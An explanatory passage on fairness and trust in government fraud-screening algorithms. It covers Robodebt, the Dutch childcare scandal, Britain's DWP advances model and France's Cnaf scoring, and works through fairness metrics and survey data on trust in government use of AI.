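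Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided people with steady earnings from those with irregular earnings. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The scheme took yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then is out of work and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight that she claimed. Although she reported everything correctly, she receives a debt notice and must disprove the debt with old payslips.

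A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. The second step of the procedure, which is to find people whose records are unusual, would have identified people who work for part of the year, even though no list of legally protected characteristics includes them. Anyone who has worked at a benefits counter could also have identified this group.

### Why fraud detection falls on people who claim benefits

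All three systems were hard on people who depended on the state for money. One reason is that claimants have to hand over details of their income, rent and relationships, so the state has more information about them to search. Another is that low earners receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. If two Dutch families each had a childcare bill of €10,000, the poorer one might receive €9,600 and the richer one €3,330. If both forgot the same signature and the office reclaimed everything, the poorer family would owe nearly three times as much. The official analysis of the Dutch model offers this difference in repayments as a partial explanation for its results.

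A model trained on past investigations can also repeat officials' choices about whom to investigate. If officials used to check immigrants more often, they will have found more immigrants' mistakes, and the model may rate immigrants as more likely to make them. Checking some applications at random would help show whether they are, and the same analysis recommends random samples for future models.

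A government could use similar software to look for tax evasion by the wealthy or for claimants it has underpaid, so none of this is inherent in the technology. The Dutch reviews raised 7% of the childcare benefits they examined, even though nobody had selected the cases to find underpayments. In May 2026, however, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop profiling citizens with large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

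### Who chooses the indicators

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023) that the usual indicators of trustworthiness would not have protected these people, because the wrong people choose them. Expert committees write the principles, and other experts certify that a system meets them. Most of these experts have a "view-from-the-top": they see the benefits of AI clearly, but the harms are abstract to them. A person with savings can risk trusting a system before knowing whether that is wise. Someone who would miss the rent if it failed needs much better evidence first, and may be right to distrust a system that a richer person is right to trust.

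They also ask who gains from a system that sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving. They draw on the sociologist Herbert Gans, who argued in 1994 that the idea of an "undeserving poor" is useful to everyone else, partly because it provides someone to blame for social problems. Software makes the sorting look objective, so once a computer has identified the cheats, other citizens need not ask whether the rules are cruel.

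The Dutch figures can be used to test the argument. A manager would probably judge the risk model by how often officials found something wrong with the applications it selected, which counts finding a missing signature as a success. The model looks quite good on this measure, because officials cut or stopped the benefit in 63% of the childcare cases. Parents choosing an indicator might have asked how many people lost a benefit to which they were entitled, how long it took to learn which document was missing, or how many euros the office reclaimed for each euro overpaid. On the last of these, the case of a parent who underpaid her own share by €100 and had to return €9,600 would score 96, while a fair system would score about 1. These measures are no harder to calculate than the manager's, and they would have pointed to the cruelty of the rules years earlier.

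Still, the argument goes too far in places. The human rights institute found that the model selected people of foreign origin 8.39 times as often. That is a conventional statistic of the kind Knowles and colleagues consider inadequate, yet it exposed a serious wrong. The office failed to calculate the number, or failed to act on it, while the model was running. Knowles and colleagues also hold that the very idea of deserving and undeserving people is discriminatory. But a benefit for low earners has to exclude high earners, and an office can do that without judging anyone's character. Affected people also want different things. A parent falsely accused of fraud wants fewer checks, while another parent may want more if fraud is using up money meant for families like hers.

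The paper calls its discussion speculative and leaves open how common this kind of distrust is, but its proposals are practical. Developers would start from real problems that the most vulnerable people have, publish what they do not yet know about possible harms, and be modest about what software can tell about a person's character. The simplest way to apply this to the list is to add to each row an indicator chosen by members of that group, and report it next to the manager's.

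### An invented clinic-booking system

Suppose a health service is building software that books clinic appointments and holds vaccination records. Its designers can find groups beyond the obvious "vaccinated" and "unvaccinated" by asking whose records might be wrong and who would be worse off.

| Group | Hopes to gain | Fears | Can avoid the system? | Earlier treatment | Main source of a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
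| Vaccinated, in frail health | Quick booking, booster reminders | Catching an infection in the waiting room | No, needs care often | Long waits among coughing patients | Conflict of values |
| Vaccinated abroad | Quick booking, a correct record | A record that shows no doses | Only by paying for private care | Staff mislaid foreign certificates | Performance gap |
| Declined a vaccine | Quick booking | A worse place in the queue, or a report to an employer | Only by paying for private care | Lectures from staff | Conflict of values or purpose |
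| Cannot have a vaccine for medical reasons | Quick booking, protection from infection | The same penalties as people who declined | No, needs care often | Repeated demands for proof | Performance gap |
| Could not get to a vaccination clinic | Evening appointments, reminders | A reputation for being unreliable | No, cannot afford private care | Clinics opened only in working hours | Performance gap |

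Some uses of the record cause little disagreement. A doctor treating a wound needs to know which tetanus jabs the patient has had, whatever the patient thinks of vaccines. Reminders help people who want them, and anyone else can turn them off.

The trouble starts when vaccination records are used for other purposes. If the clinic gave vaccinated patients earlier appointments, some people would call this a fair reward for protecting others, but some would say the clinic should treat the sickest patients first. If the service passed records to employers or the immigration authorities, it could harm patients even if the software worked perfectly, and some of them would stop seeing a doctor.

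A third use is easier to miss. The software might use a missed vaccination to help predict who will fail to turn up, so that the clinic can book two patients into the same slot. A cleaner who missed her vaccination because she could not get to a clinic during working hours would then wait longer whenever she was ill. Nobody on the design team would have decided to penalise unvaccinated patients, and the description of the booking feature might not mention vaccination. The team will catch this in the first step of the procedure only if it lists every use of each piece of information.

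The health service could therefore restrict the record to treatment and reminders, and bar any other use in both the software and the contract. That would calm most of the unvaccinated patients' fears but do nothing for the frail patient in the waiting room. To protect her, the clinic could ask all patients about symptoms when they book, and see those with a cough at separate times. This would probably work better than checking vaccination records, since vaccinated people can carry infections too. She might still want unvaccinated patients kept apart during a serious outbreak, and no design will resolve that disagreement.

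### How a list can mislead

A group can be too broad. Suppose the clinic's records show 1,000 patients as unvaccinated, but 150 of them were vaccinated abroad. The group's 15% error rate may look like an ordinary data problem, even though every error affects someone vaccinated abroad. The best sign that a row needs splitting is that its members would answer one of the five questions differently. People who declined a vaccine and people who are allergic to it fear the same penalty, but only the first group could avoid it by changing their minds.

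Designers can also miss people who have several disadvantages at once. Suppose the clinic offers telephone interpreters to patients who don't speak the national language, and a text service to patients who are deaf. Each group can now book an appointment, but a deaf immigrant who cannot read the language can use neither service. The harm to people in two disadvantaged groups can exceed the sum of the harms to each group. Knowles and colleagues take this idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who called it *intersectionality*.

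Overlaps also make simple fixes less effective. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that changing one characteristic of a selected applicant would probably have left them in the highest risk group, because their other characteristics also raised the score. Deleting the nationality question might have done little for a low-income single mother who had arrived two years earlier. Nobody can examine every combination, since five yes-or-no characteristics already produce 32. It makes sense to begin with overlaps where someone can explain how the harm would happen, as with the deaf immigrant, and look for the rest by measuring error rates.

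Finally, recording a division can deepen it. Once an office has a field for nationality, officials can search by it. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the Dutch tax office should have deleted its data on dual nationality in 2014 but still held such entries for over 1.4 million people in May 2018. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Officials also used the risk scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and in inquiries into terrorist financing.

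Yet an office that doesn't record which groups people belong to can't find out whether it is discriminating. The human rights institute could compare people of Dutch and foreign origin only because data on origin existed. One compromise is to let a separate body, such as a statistics agency, hold the sensitive data and report only totals, so that the officials who decide cases never see it. Even this is often unnecessary, because an office can list the groups without recording who belongs to them. The clinic can talk to 30 people vaccinated abroad to find out why its records fail them, without adding a country of birth to every patient's file.

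## Testing whether the system works equally well for each group

Once designers have a list of groups, they can count the system's mistakes for each one. The result depends on which mistakes they count. A screener can treat two groups identically by one reasonable measure and very differently by another, and better engineering often can't make the groups equal on both.

### Four measures of one screener

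Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings and 1,000 with steady earnings. Irregular earnings are hard to report, so 200 people in that group have made a wrongful claim (one for money they are not entitled to), compared with only 50 people with steady earnings. A screener flags some claims for an official to review.

| | Irregular earnings | Steady earnings |
|---|---|---|
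| Wrongful claims | 200 | 50 |
| Wrongful claims that the screener flags | 120 | 30 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 950 |
| Correct claims that the screener flags | 80 | 20 |
| All flags | 200 | 50 |

Three measures come straight from these counts.

- The *true positive rate* is the share of wrongful claims that the screener flags. It is 60% in both groups.
- *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. It is also 60% in both groups.
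- The *false positive rate* is the share of correct claims that the screener flags by mistake. It is 10% for people with irregular earnings (80 of 800) and 2.1% for people with steady earnings (20 of 950).

Among people who have claimed correctly, those with irregular earnings are nearly five times as likely to face a review. A manager who looked only at the true positive rate and precision would wrongly conclude that the screener works equally well for everyone.

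A fourth measure, *calibration*, applies to screeners that give each claim a score. A screener is calibrated if a given score means the same thing in every group. For example, about 30 of every 100 claims with a score of 0.3 should be wrongful, whichever group the claimants belong to. Without calibration, an official would need to know a claimant's group to interpret the score.

Overall accuracy, which software sellers like to quote, is much less useful. This screener is correct on 90% of the 2,000 claims, but a screener that never flagged anybody would be correct on 87.5%.

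### Why the measures conflict

The gap in false positive rates isn't a fault in this particular screener. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the share of the group's claims that are wrongful, PPV is precision and TPR is the true positive rate. The identity follows from counting. Among people with irregular earnings, the screener flags 60% of the 200 wrongful claims, or 120. Its precision is 60%, so 120 right flags come with 80 wrong ones. Those 80 are 10% of the 800 correct claims, which is the false positive rate.

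Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the ratio of wrongful to correct claims, which is 1 to 4 for people with irregular earnings and 1 to 19 for people with steady earnings.

The office could make any two of the measures equal, but the third would then differ. In each cell below, the figure for irregular earnings comes first.

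| What the office makes equal | True positive rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and precision | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% | 10% and 2.1% |
| True positive rate and false positive rate | 60% and 60% | 60% and 24% | 10% and 10% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 12.5% and 60% | 60% and 60% | 2.1% and 2.1% |

In the middle row, the system reaches equality by wrongly flagging another 75 people with steady earnings. In the bottom row, it lets through 175 of the 200 wrongful claims from people with irregular earnings. Testing can't settle which gap to accept, because that depends on values.

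Chouldechova used the identity to explain the results of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the tool had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. A calibrated score generally cannot also have the same average for honest people in both groups and the same average for wrongful claimants in both groups.

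*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these conflicts disappear only if the groups have the same share of wrongful claims or the screener makes no mistakes. Neither is likely in a benefits office, but an office can move towards both. Better predictions would mean fewer wrong flags for everybody. If the office filled in people's earnings for them, and wrongful claims among people with irregular earnings fell from 200 to 50, all the measures could be equal without changing the principle the screener works on.

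The false positive rate can also mislead, because it can fall without sparing anyone a needless review. Suppose 800 more people with irregular earnings join the scheme, all with correct claims that the screener never flags. The rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the same 80 people still face a needless review. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the same point about defendants whom a court detains. If an office publishes the counts as well as the percentages, readers can easily see when a rate has fallen for this reason.

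### Rates that reflect who was investigated

All these calculations require knowing which claims are wrongful, but an office knows only what its investigators found, and they never looked at most claims.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 immigrants and 100 of 1,000 citizens have made wrongful claims. Officials check a random 800 of the immigrants and a random 200 of the citizens, and find about 80 wrongful claims among the immigrants and about 20 among the citizens. If the office treats everyone it did not check as honest, its records show rates of 8% and 2%. A screener trained on these records would wrongly rate immigrants as four times as risky, and a test using the same records would seem to confirm that rating.

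The remedy is to check people at random, as the official analysis of the Dutch model recommended. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random checks to estimate its losses. In 2025–26 the DWP sampled benefits that made up 91% of its benefit spending. Random checks also let outsiders test a screening model. In Sweden, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined the model that the social insurance agency used to select people for checks on a benefit for parents of sick children. They compared the people it selected with a random sample of claimants, and reported in 2024 that it disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree.

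Random checks don't remove every problem, because officials still decide what counts as a claimant's mistake. DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from another benefit, even when its own records show it pays them that benefit. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018–19 because it considers these the department's errors. A screener trained on DWP's labels would learn to look for claimants like those blamed for them.

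### Spending as a stand-in for need

A system can predict its target equally well for two groups and still treat one of them badly if it is the wrong target. The best-known example is an American algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. The programme was for people with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

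*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Selecting equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

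The study compared races, but part of its explanation is poverty. A patient who can't take time off work or pay for transport sees a doctor less often, and so costs less, even if she has insurance. An algorithm that uses spending to measure need will rate her as healthier than a richer patient with equally severe diabetes.

A tester who measured only errors in predicted cost would have passed the algorithm. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with the patients' actual illnesses. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

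A similar problem can arise when a model predicts an official decision. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's model for finding children in danger, which used records on 3.9 million children. The model predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families. Many severely abused children are never separated, because programmes are full, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the case. Even among the children who were separated, the model missed about one in four. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

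### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to find requests that may be fraudulent and refer them to an official, who decides whether to pay.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) tests the model on requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, analysts calculated how often the model referred a request and how often a referral was "correct" (a form of precision). They then divided each figure by a comparison group's figure, so a result of 2 means twice as often. DWP calls any result below 0.80 or above 1.25 notable.

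| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model performs badly for people aged 55 to 65. It refers their requests nearly three times as often, and those referrals are correct much less often. DWP admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for older claimants.

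Non-UK nationals are in the same position as the people with irregular earnings in the invented example. The model's precision is almost the same for them as for UK nationals, but it refers them 2.27 times as often. So for the same number of requests from each group, at least 2.27 times as many non-UK nationals as UK nationals go through a review that ends in their favour.

DWP judged the result for couples "good" because the model refers couples less often and its referrals of couples are also less often correct. This is a weak test, since the two figures only have to move in the same direction to pass. If officials refused 40% of the single people the model refers, then out of 1,000 such referrals they would refuse 400 people and clear 600. If couples made as many requests as those single people had, the model would refer 830, and officials would refuse about 80 and clear 750. More couples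 than single people would face a needless review, even though the model referred fewer of them.

DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the official refuses to pay, so a wrongful refusal improves the model's score. To guard against this, the department mixes referrals with a random sample that includes requests the model rated low-risk, and officials don't know which are which. These checks show that the model is 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraudulent requests, but they can't reveal a mistake that officials make equally often with referred and randomly selected requests.

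The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and promised to retrain it. It argued mainly that a person always makes the decision and that a referral typically delays payment by only a day. But that figure is the median for requests that officials approved, so it does not reflect the longest waits or the people officials wrongly refused.

The model's benefits look modest. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the software.

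The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, also looked into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) closed the matter in August, partly because DWP had shown that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. That is weak reassurance, since the model still referred non-UK nationals far more often. As with the Dutch model, other characteristics can raise the same people's scores.

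DWP is now testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again says that staff will make every decision. Mistakes could cost people more this time, because these reviews can affect the benefit itself and not just an advance on it.

### France's model for family benefits

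France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, gives households a monthly risk score and checks those with the highest scores. It began using a new version of its scoring model in January 2026. The model targets overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months.

Before the launch, Cnaf examined how the model would affect single parents and discussed the results with an ethics committee that included claimants' associations. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records that 31% of single parents' files contained a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. Single parents accounted for 27% of the large, long overpayments, but under the old model they made up 43% of the households with scores in the top 5% and 49% of those in the top 1%.

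Single parents' higher risk explains only part of this. If a screener made no mistakes and chose at random among the households with large overpayments, 27% of the households it chose would be single parents. A real screener ranks households by estimated risk, so a group with a higher average risk is overrepresented at the top of the list. Officials work down from the top, so the fewer households they check, the larger the share who are single parents. Cnaf expected single parents to make up about half of the checks if it examined 138,000 households, but only 40–43% if it examined 690,000. Checking more households would therefore spread the checks more evenly, but more people in every group would be checked.

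Cnaf replied that its model follows the rules of each benefit, some of which cause more errors than others, and does not target types of family. It had excluded gender and nationality from the start. It couldn't exclude income, because many benefits depend on it, and said the only alternative was to select households at random. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) shows that committee members accepted there was little risk of direct discrimination but wanted Cnaf to look for indirect discrimination. They also pointed out that somebody has to choose which criteria of fairness to apply, because no algorithm can satisfy them all.

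Some members asked why the model looked only for overpayments when errors can also leave people with too little. Cnaf answered that claimants or officials eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to correct as many errors as possible. A poor family may see it differently, since it has to get by until somebody corrects the underpayment. Cnaf also declined to test a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000, because it would have had to rebuild the model.

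One change helped a little. Since March 2025, the government has used data from employers and other bodies to fill in claimants' income for two major benefits. In the version of the model that accounts for this, the share of single parents in the top 5% falls from 43% to 40%. Making the form easier produced this improvement, and it also helps claimants avoid errors.

The model's opponents want the courts to ban it. By January 2026, 25 organisations had joined a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that the French ombudsperson told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm discriminated. Cnaf has published the source code of the new version so outsiders can examine it.

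Source code and scores don't show whom officials check. Under the old model, officials left 37% of the households with the highest scores unchecked for at least a year. If they tended to skip one group and pursue another, a test of the model alone would miss it. The working group therefore asked Cnaf to collect data on real checks after the launch, and to repeat its analysis for nationality and disability. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of decisions to audit a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in real use. It follows people through each stage of recruitment, which can reveal whether a gap between groups begins with the software or with the staff who use it.

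### Groups that are hard to measure

Missing data severely limited DWP's test. The department asks claimants about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, but answering is optional. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer, and too few of the people the model referred had answered. DWP could therefore test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

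An office can test only the divisions it has data on, which depend on its work. A benefits office knows its claimants' incomes, but a clinic or an identity service usually doesn't. A clinic might use the average income of a patient's neighbourhood instead, which will misclassify a poor family on a rich street. A clinic knows who has been vaccinated, but a benefits office has no reason to. European data protection law gives special protection to data on health, ethnic origin and political opinions, although the European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect bias if they meet strict conditions. Income has no such protection, so testing for a gap between rich and poor is legally easier than testing for one between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, or between liberals and conservatives.

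An office can test its system without adding a sensitive field to everyone's file. It can ask volunteers to state their group and then compare their results, though people who distrust the office will be the least likely to volunteer. It can also submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a foreign-sounding name. This shows whether the detail affects the decision, but not whether the group suffers because its members differ in other ways.

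Another approach is to look first for clusters of people whom the system treats unusually, and then ask who is in them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) did this for risk scores that an education agency had given to more than 250,000 students. The tool had no data on the students' origins and grouped them by other characteristics. The results pointed to a disparity already known to researchers, between students with a non-European migration background and the rest. The method needs people who can recognise what the members of a cluster have in common, and the paper presents it as a starting point for experts to judge whether there is discrimination.

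Error rates for small groups are hard to measure even when the data exist. If a screener wrongly flags 80 of 800 people, its true false positive rate is probably between 8% and 12%. If it wrongly flags 4 of 40, the measured rate is still 10%, but the true rate could be from 3% to 24%. DWP found that its model was 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over as people aged 35 to 44, but the older group was unusual and made up only 0.1% of the data, so DWP advised caution. An office can combine several years of data or check more cases from a small group. It should not report "no significant difference" as though it meant "no difference", because with 40 people even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

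People who never applied are the hardest to count. The National Audit Office reports that British claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own errors, such as not telling DWP about a change in their circumstances. DWP publishes this figure separately from its fraud and error statistics, and it covers only people who already receive a benefit. Neither set of statistics includes people who gave up after reading a confusing form, or entitled people who were put off by a warning.

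To find people who don't claim a benefit they are owed, an office has to look beyond its own files to the whole population. It can survey households, identify those entitled to the benefit, and check how many of them in each group receive it. It can also watch people from each group try to apply and note where they stop. Members of the French ethics committee called work on unclaimed benefits an essential counterpart to the search for overpayments, and Cnaf agreed to spend part of its next meeting on it.

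## Measuring who trusts the system and whether distrust is justified

People may refuse to use a system that works well for them, or rely completely on one that works badly. Once an office has tested how well its system works for each group, it should find out how much each group trusts the system and compare the two results. The right response depends on the combination of performance and trust, as the table shows for four invented groups of gas customers.

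| Group | Do they trust the fingerprint check? | Is it trustworthy to them? | What the ministry should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers like the clerk | Yes | Yes | Keep it, and go on testing it |
| Bricklayers who have not used it yet | Yes | No | Warn them now, then repair it |
| Bricklayers whom it has rejected | No | No | Repair it before asking for their trust |
| Office workers whom officials once struck off a ration list by mistake | No | Yes | Show them evidence that it works |

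The bricklayers who have not used the reader are most at risk, because they expect it to work and have made no other plans. A warning gives them time to find other documents, but it should not replace repairing the reader. Advertising the check to bricklayers it has already rejected would be worse than doing nothing, because their distrust leads them to save enough to pay the market price.

The office workers in the last row would gain from trusting the check, but they need a reason to. The ministry could publish the error rate for people like them, or let someone they already trust inspect the system.

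Group totals can hide a mismatch between who trusts the reader and who it works for. Suppose the reader works for 50 of 100 manual workers, and 50 of the 100 trust it. If these are the same 50 people, everyone has judged it correctly. If it works only for the 50 who distrust it, everyone is wrong, but the totals are the same. The ministry can check for this by asking a sample of people how much they trust the reader before they use it, then recording whether it works for each of them.

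### Who trusts government, and who trusts its use of AI

The most useful recent figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It surveyed adults in 33 member countries and five countries that want to join, and received 76,927 valid responses, most of them between September and December 2025 (OECD, 2026). Respondents rated their trust in their national government from 0 to 10. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) counts 6 to 10 as trust and 0 to 4 as little or no trust. On average, 40% of people in member countries trusted their government and 43% had little or no trust in it.

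The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) compares the share of each group that trusts the government.

| Groups compared | First group | Second group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who feel they have a say in what government does, and people who don't | 69% | 22% | 47 |
| Supporters of a governing party, and everyone else | 54% | 28% | 26 |
| People without money worries, and people with them | 53% | 35% | 18 |
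| People with a post-secondary degree, and people who did not finish secondary school | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| People outside any group that faces discrimination, and people who say they belong to one | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Men and women | 44% | 37% | 7 |
| People aged 50 and over, and people aged 18–29 | 43% | 38% | 5 |

These categories only roughly match the divisions between rich and poor or liberal and conservative. The question about money measures financial worry, not income. The question about party records whether the respondent's party is in government, so liberals and conservatives can swap categories after an election. Other gaps can reverse too. In Britain, less educated people trusted the government more than highly educated people did, by eight points in 2021 and seven in 2023. By 2025, after a change of government, they trusted it less than highly educated people did, by 31 points.

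Party also affects trust in officials who are supposed to be neutral. In the 17 countries with data for all three surveys, government supporters trusted the civil service more than others did, and the gap grew from 10 points in 2021 to 15 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from falling trust among people who had not voted for the government. When a civil service launches a benefits screener, some people may therefore distrust it for reasons that have little to do with the screener.

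When the OECD adjusts for other differences between people, the party gap falls from 26 points to about 10, the education gap to about four, and the gaps for money worries and discrimination to about two each. Money worries and discrimination may still matter more than these small gaps suggest, because the OECD also adjusted for 27 opinions about government, such as whether it treats benefit claims fairly. If people with money worries distrust the government because they think it treats their claims unfairly, adjusting for that opinion removes the gap even though the gap is real. The OECD warns that the analysis doesn't show what causes trust.

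The survey also asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% were not confident of any of them. More people were confident of better-tailored services (43%) than of fair treatment (35%) or protection of their personal information (32%).

Among people with little education, 42% had no confidence in any outcome of their government's use of AI, compared with 28% of the highly educated. The share was 40% among people who feel they may face discrimination and 37% among people with money worries. People aged 50 and over trust government slightly more than young adults do, but 41% of them had no confidence in its use of AI, compared with 24% of people under 30. Similarly, most Norwegians trust their government, but over 40% had no confidence in its use of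 AI. An office therefore can't assume that people who trust it will also trust its software.

In a 2024 OECD survey, people were asked about using AI to help process applications for social programmes, which is closer to a benefits screener. 40% thought it was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure.

### What vaccination shows about trust and use

Distrust matters most to a designer when it leads people to go without a service. The best evidence on this comes from COVID-19 vaccination. *Mistrust in public health institutions is a stronger predictor of vaccine hesitancy* (Choi and Fox, 2022) surveyed 5,446 American adults repeatedly. By the last survey, in July 2021, only 49% of those who mistrusted public health institutions had been vaccinated.

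*Mistrust of public institutions is a stronger predictor of vaccine hesitancy* (Hedrih, 2023) compares this with the 93% figure for people who trusted those institutions but not Donald Trump. However, the two groups differ in both kinds of trust, because the 49% group includes many people who trusted Trump. The table separates trust in institutions from trust in Trump. The 84% figure is calculated from the overall vaccination rate of 72% and the sizes of the groups.

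| Share vaccinated | Trusted Trump | Did not trust Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrusted public health institutions | 41% | 56% |
| Trusted public health institutions | About 84% | 93% |

Among people who didn't trust Trump, those who trusted public health institutions were 37 percentage points more likely to be vaccinated. Trust in Trump made a smaller difference, of 15 points among people who mistrusted the institutions and about nine among those who trusted them. This fits the study's conclusion that mistrust of institutions was the stronger predictor.

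A correlation like this can help a health service predict who will stay away. It doesn't show that raising trust would bring them in, because people who refuse a vaccine may lose trust afterwards, when officials criticise or penalise them. Axios (2021) reported that trust in the federal government among unvaccinated Americans fell from 43% in the first half of 2021 to 22% in the second half, while among vaccinated people it fell only from 67% to 60%.

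Even that fall is hard to interpret, because the people in the unvaccinated group were changing. Suppose 43 of 100 unvaccinated people trust the government, and 27 of those 43 then get vaccinated. The share of unvaccinated people who trust the government falls from 43% to 22% (16 of 73), although nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers can find out whether distrust came before vaccine refusal by measuring trust before the vaccine exists. *Mistrust and Missed Shots* linked over 22,000 New Zealanders' answers about trust in 2014, 2016 and 2018 to their later COVID-19 vaccination records. Those who had reported more trust got vaccinated sooner and were less likely to refuse, and refusing the vaccine can't have caused distrust reported years earlier.

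Distrust and low use might still share a cause, such as poverty, which can make people distrust the state and make it hard to reach a clinic. Researchers can adjust for causes they have measured. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions*, a review, describes a 2016 study of 1,253 American parents. The odds that a child was not fully vaccinated were about twice as high if the parent distrusted government, after adjusting for income, education, race, religiousness and age. That makes poverty a less likely explanation, but unmeasured causes may remain. To learn whether more trust would increase use, a health service could give evidence about a vaccine to some patients chosen at random and compare them with the rest.

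Choi and Fox also found that many people who mistrusted public health institutions still trusted doctors, family and friends. A health service might reach these people through a family doctor, if the doctor has looked at the evidence and agrees with it.

### Why people may be right to distrust a system that works

The philosopher Naomi Scheman has argued that it can be rational to distrust a trustworthy institution. If institutions have discriminated against people like you, you have evidence against them that other people lack. You can't see inside a new AI system, so you have to judge it partly by those institutions' record.

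An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that nine in ten of a ministry's past systems worked well for people with steady earnings, but only three in ten did for people with irregular earnings. The ministry launches a screener that works well for both groups. An outside auditor tests it for each group and approves it for both. The auditor approves 90% of systems that work and 20% of systems that don't.

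| Out of 100 systems like this one | Steady earnings | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and the auditor approves them | 81 | 27 |
| Fail, but the auditor approves them | 2 | 14 |
| Chance that an approved system works | 98% | 66% |

Both groups have read the same audit and reasoned correctly, but people with irregular earnings should still think there is about a one in three chance that the screener will fail them. If a mistake could leave them unable to pay rent, it would be sensible for them to stay wary. Telling them they have misunderstood the audit would be false and insulting. A stricter auditor would help more. If the auditor approved only 5% of failing systems, the chance that an approved system fails them would drop to 11%.

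Distrust can also be useful to the institution. Lahusen and colleagues recommend "watchful trust", a willingness to rely on a system combined with enough distrust to keep checking it. They mean this mainly for developers, officials and regulators, but it suits claimants too. A claimant with watchful trust applies through the screener but keeps her payslips and reads the decision carefully. If she finds a mistake and reports it, the office learns of a problem that its own tests missed. She can do this only if the decision comes with an explanation and somebody answers her complaint.

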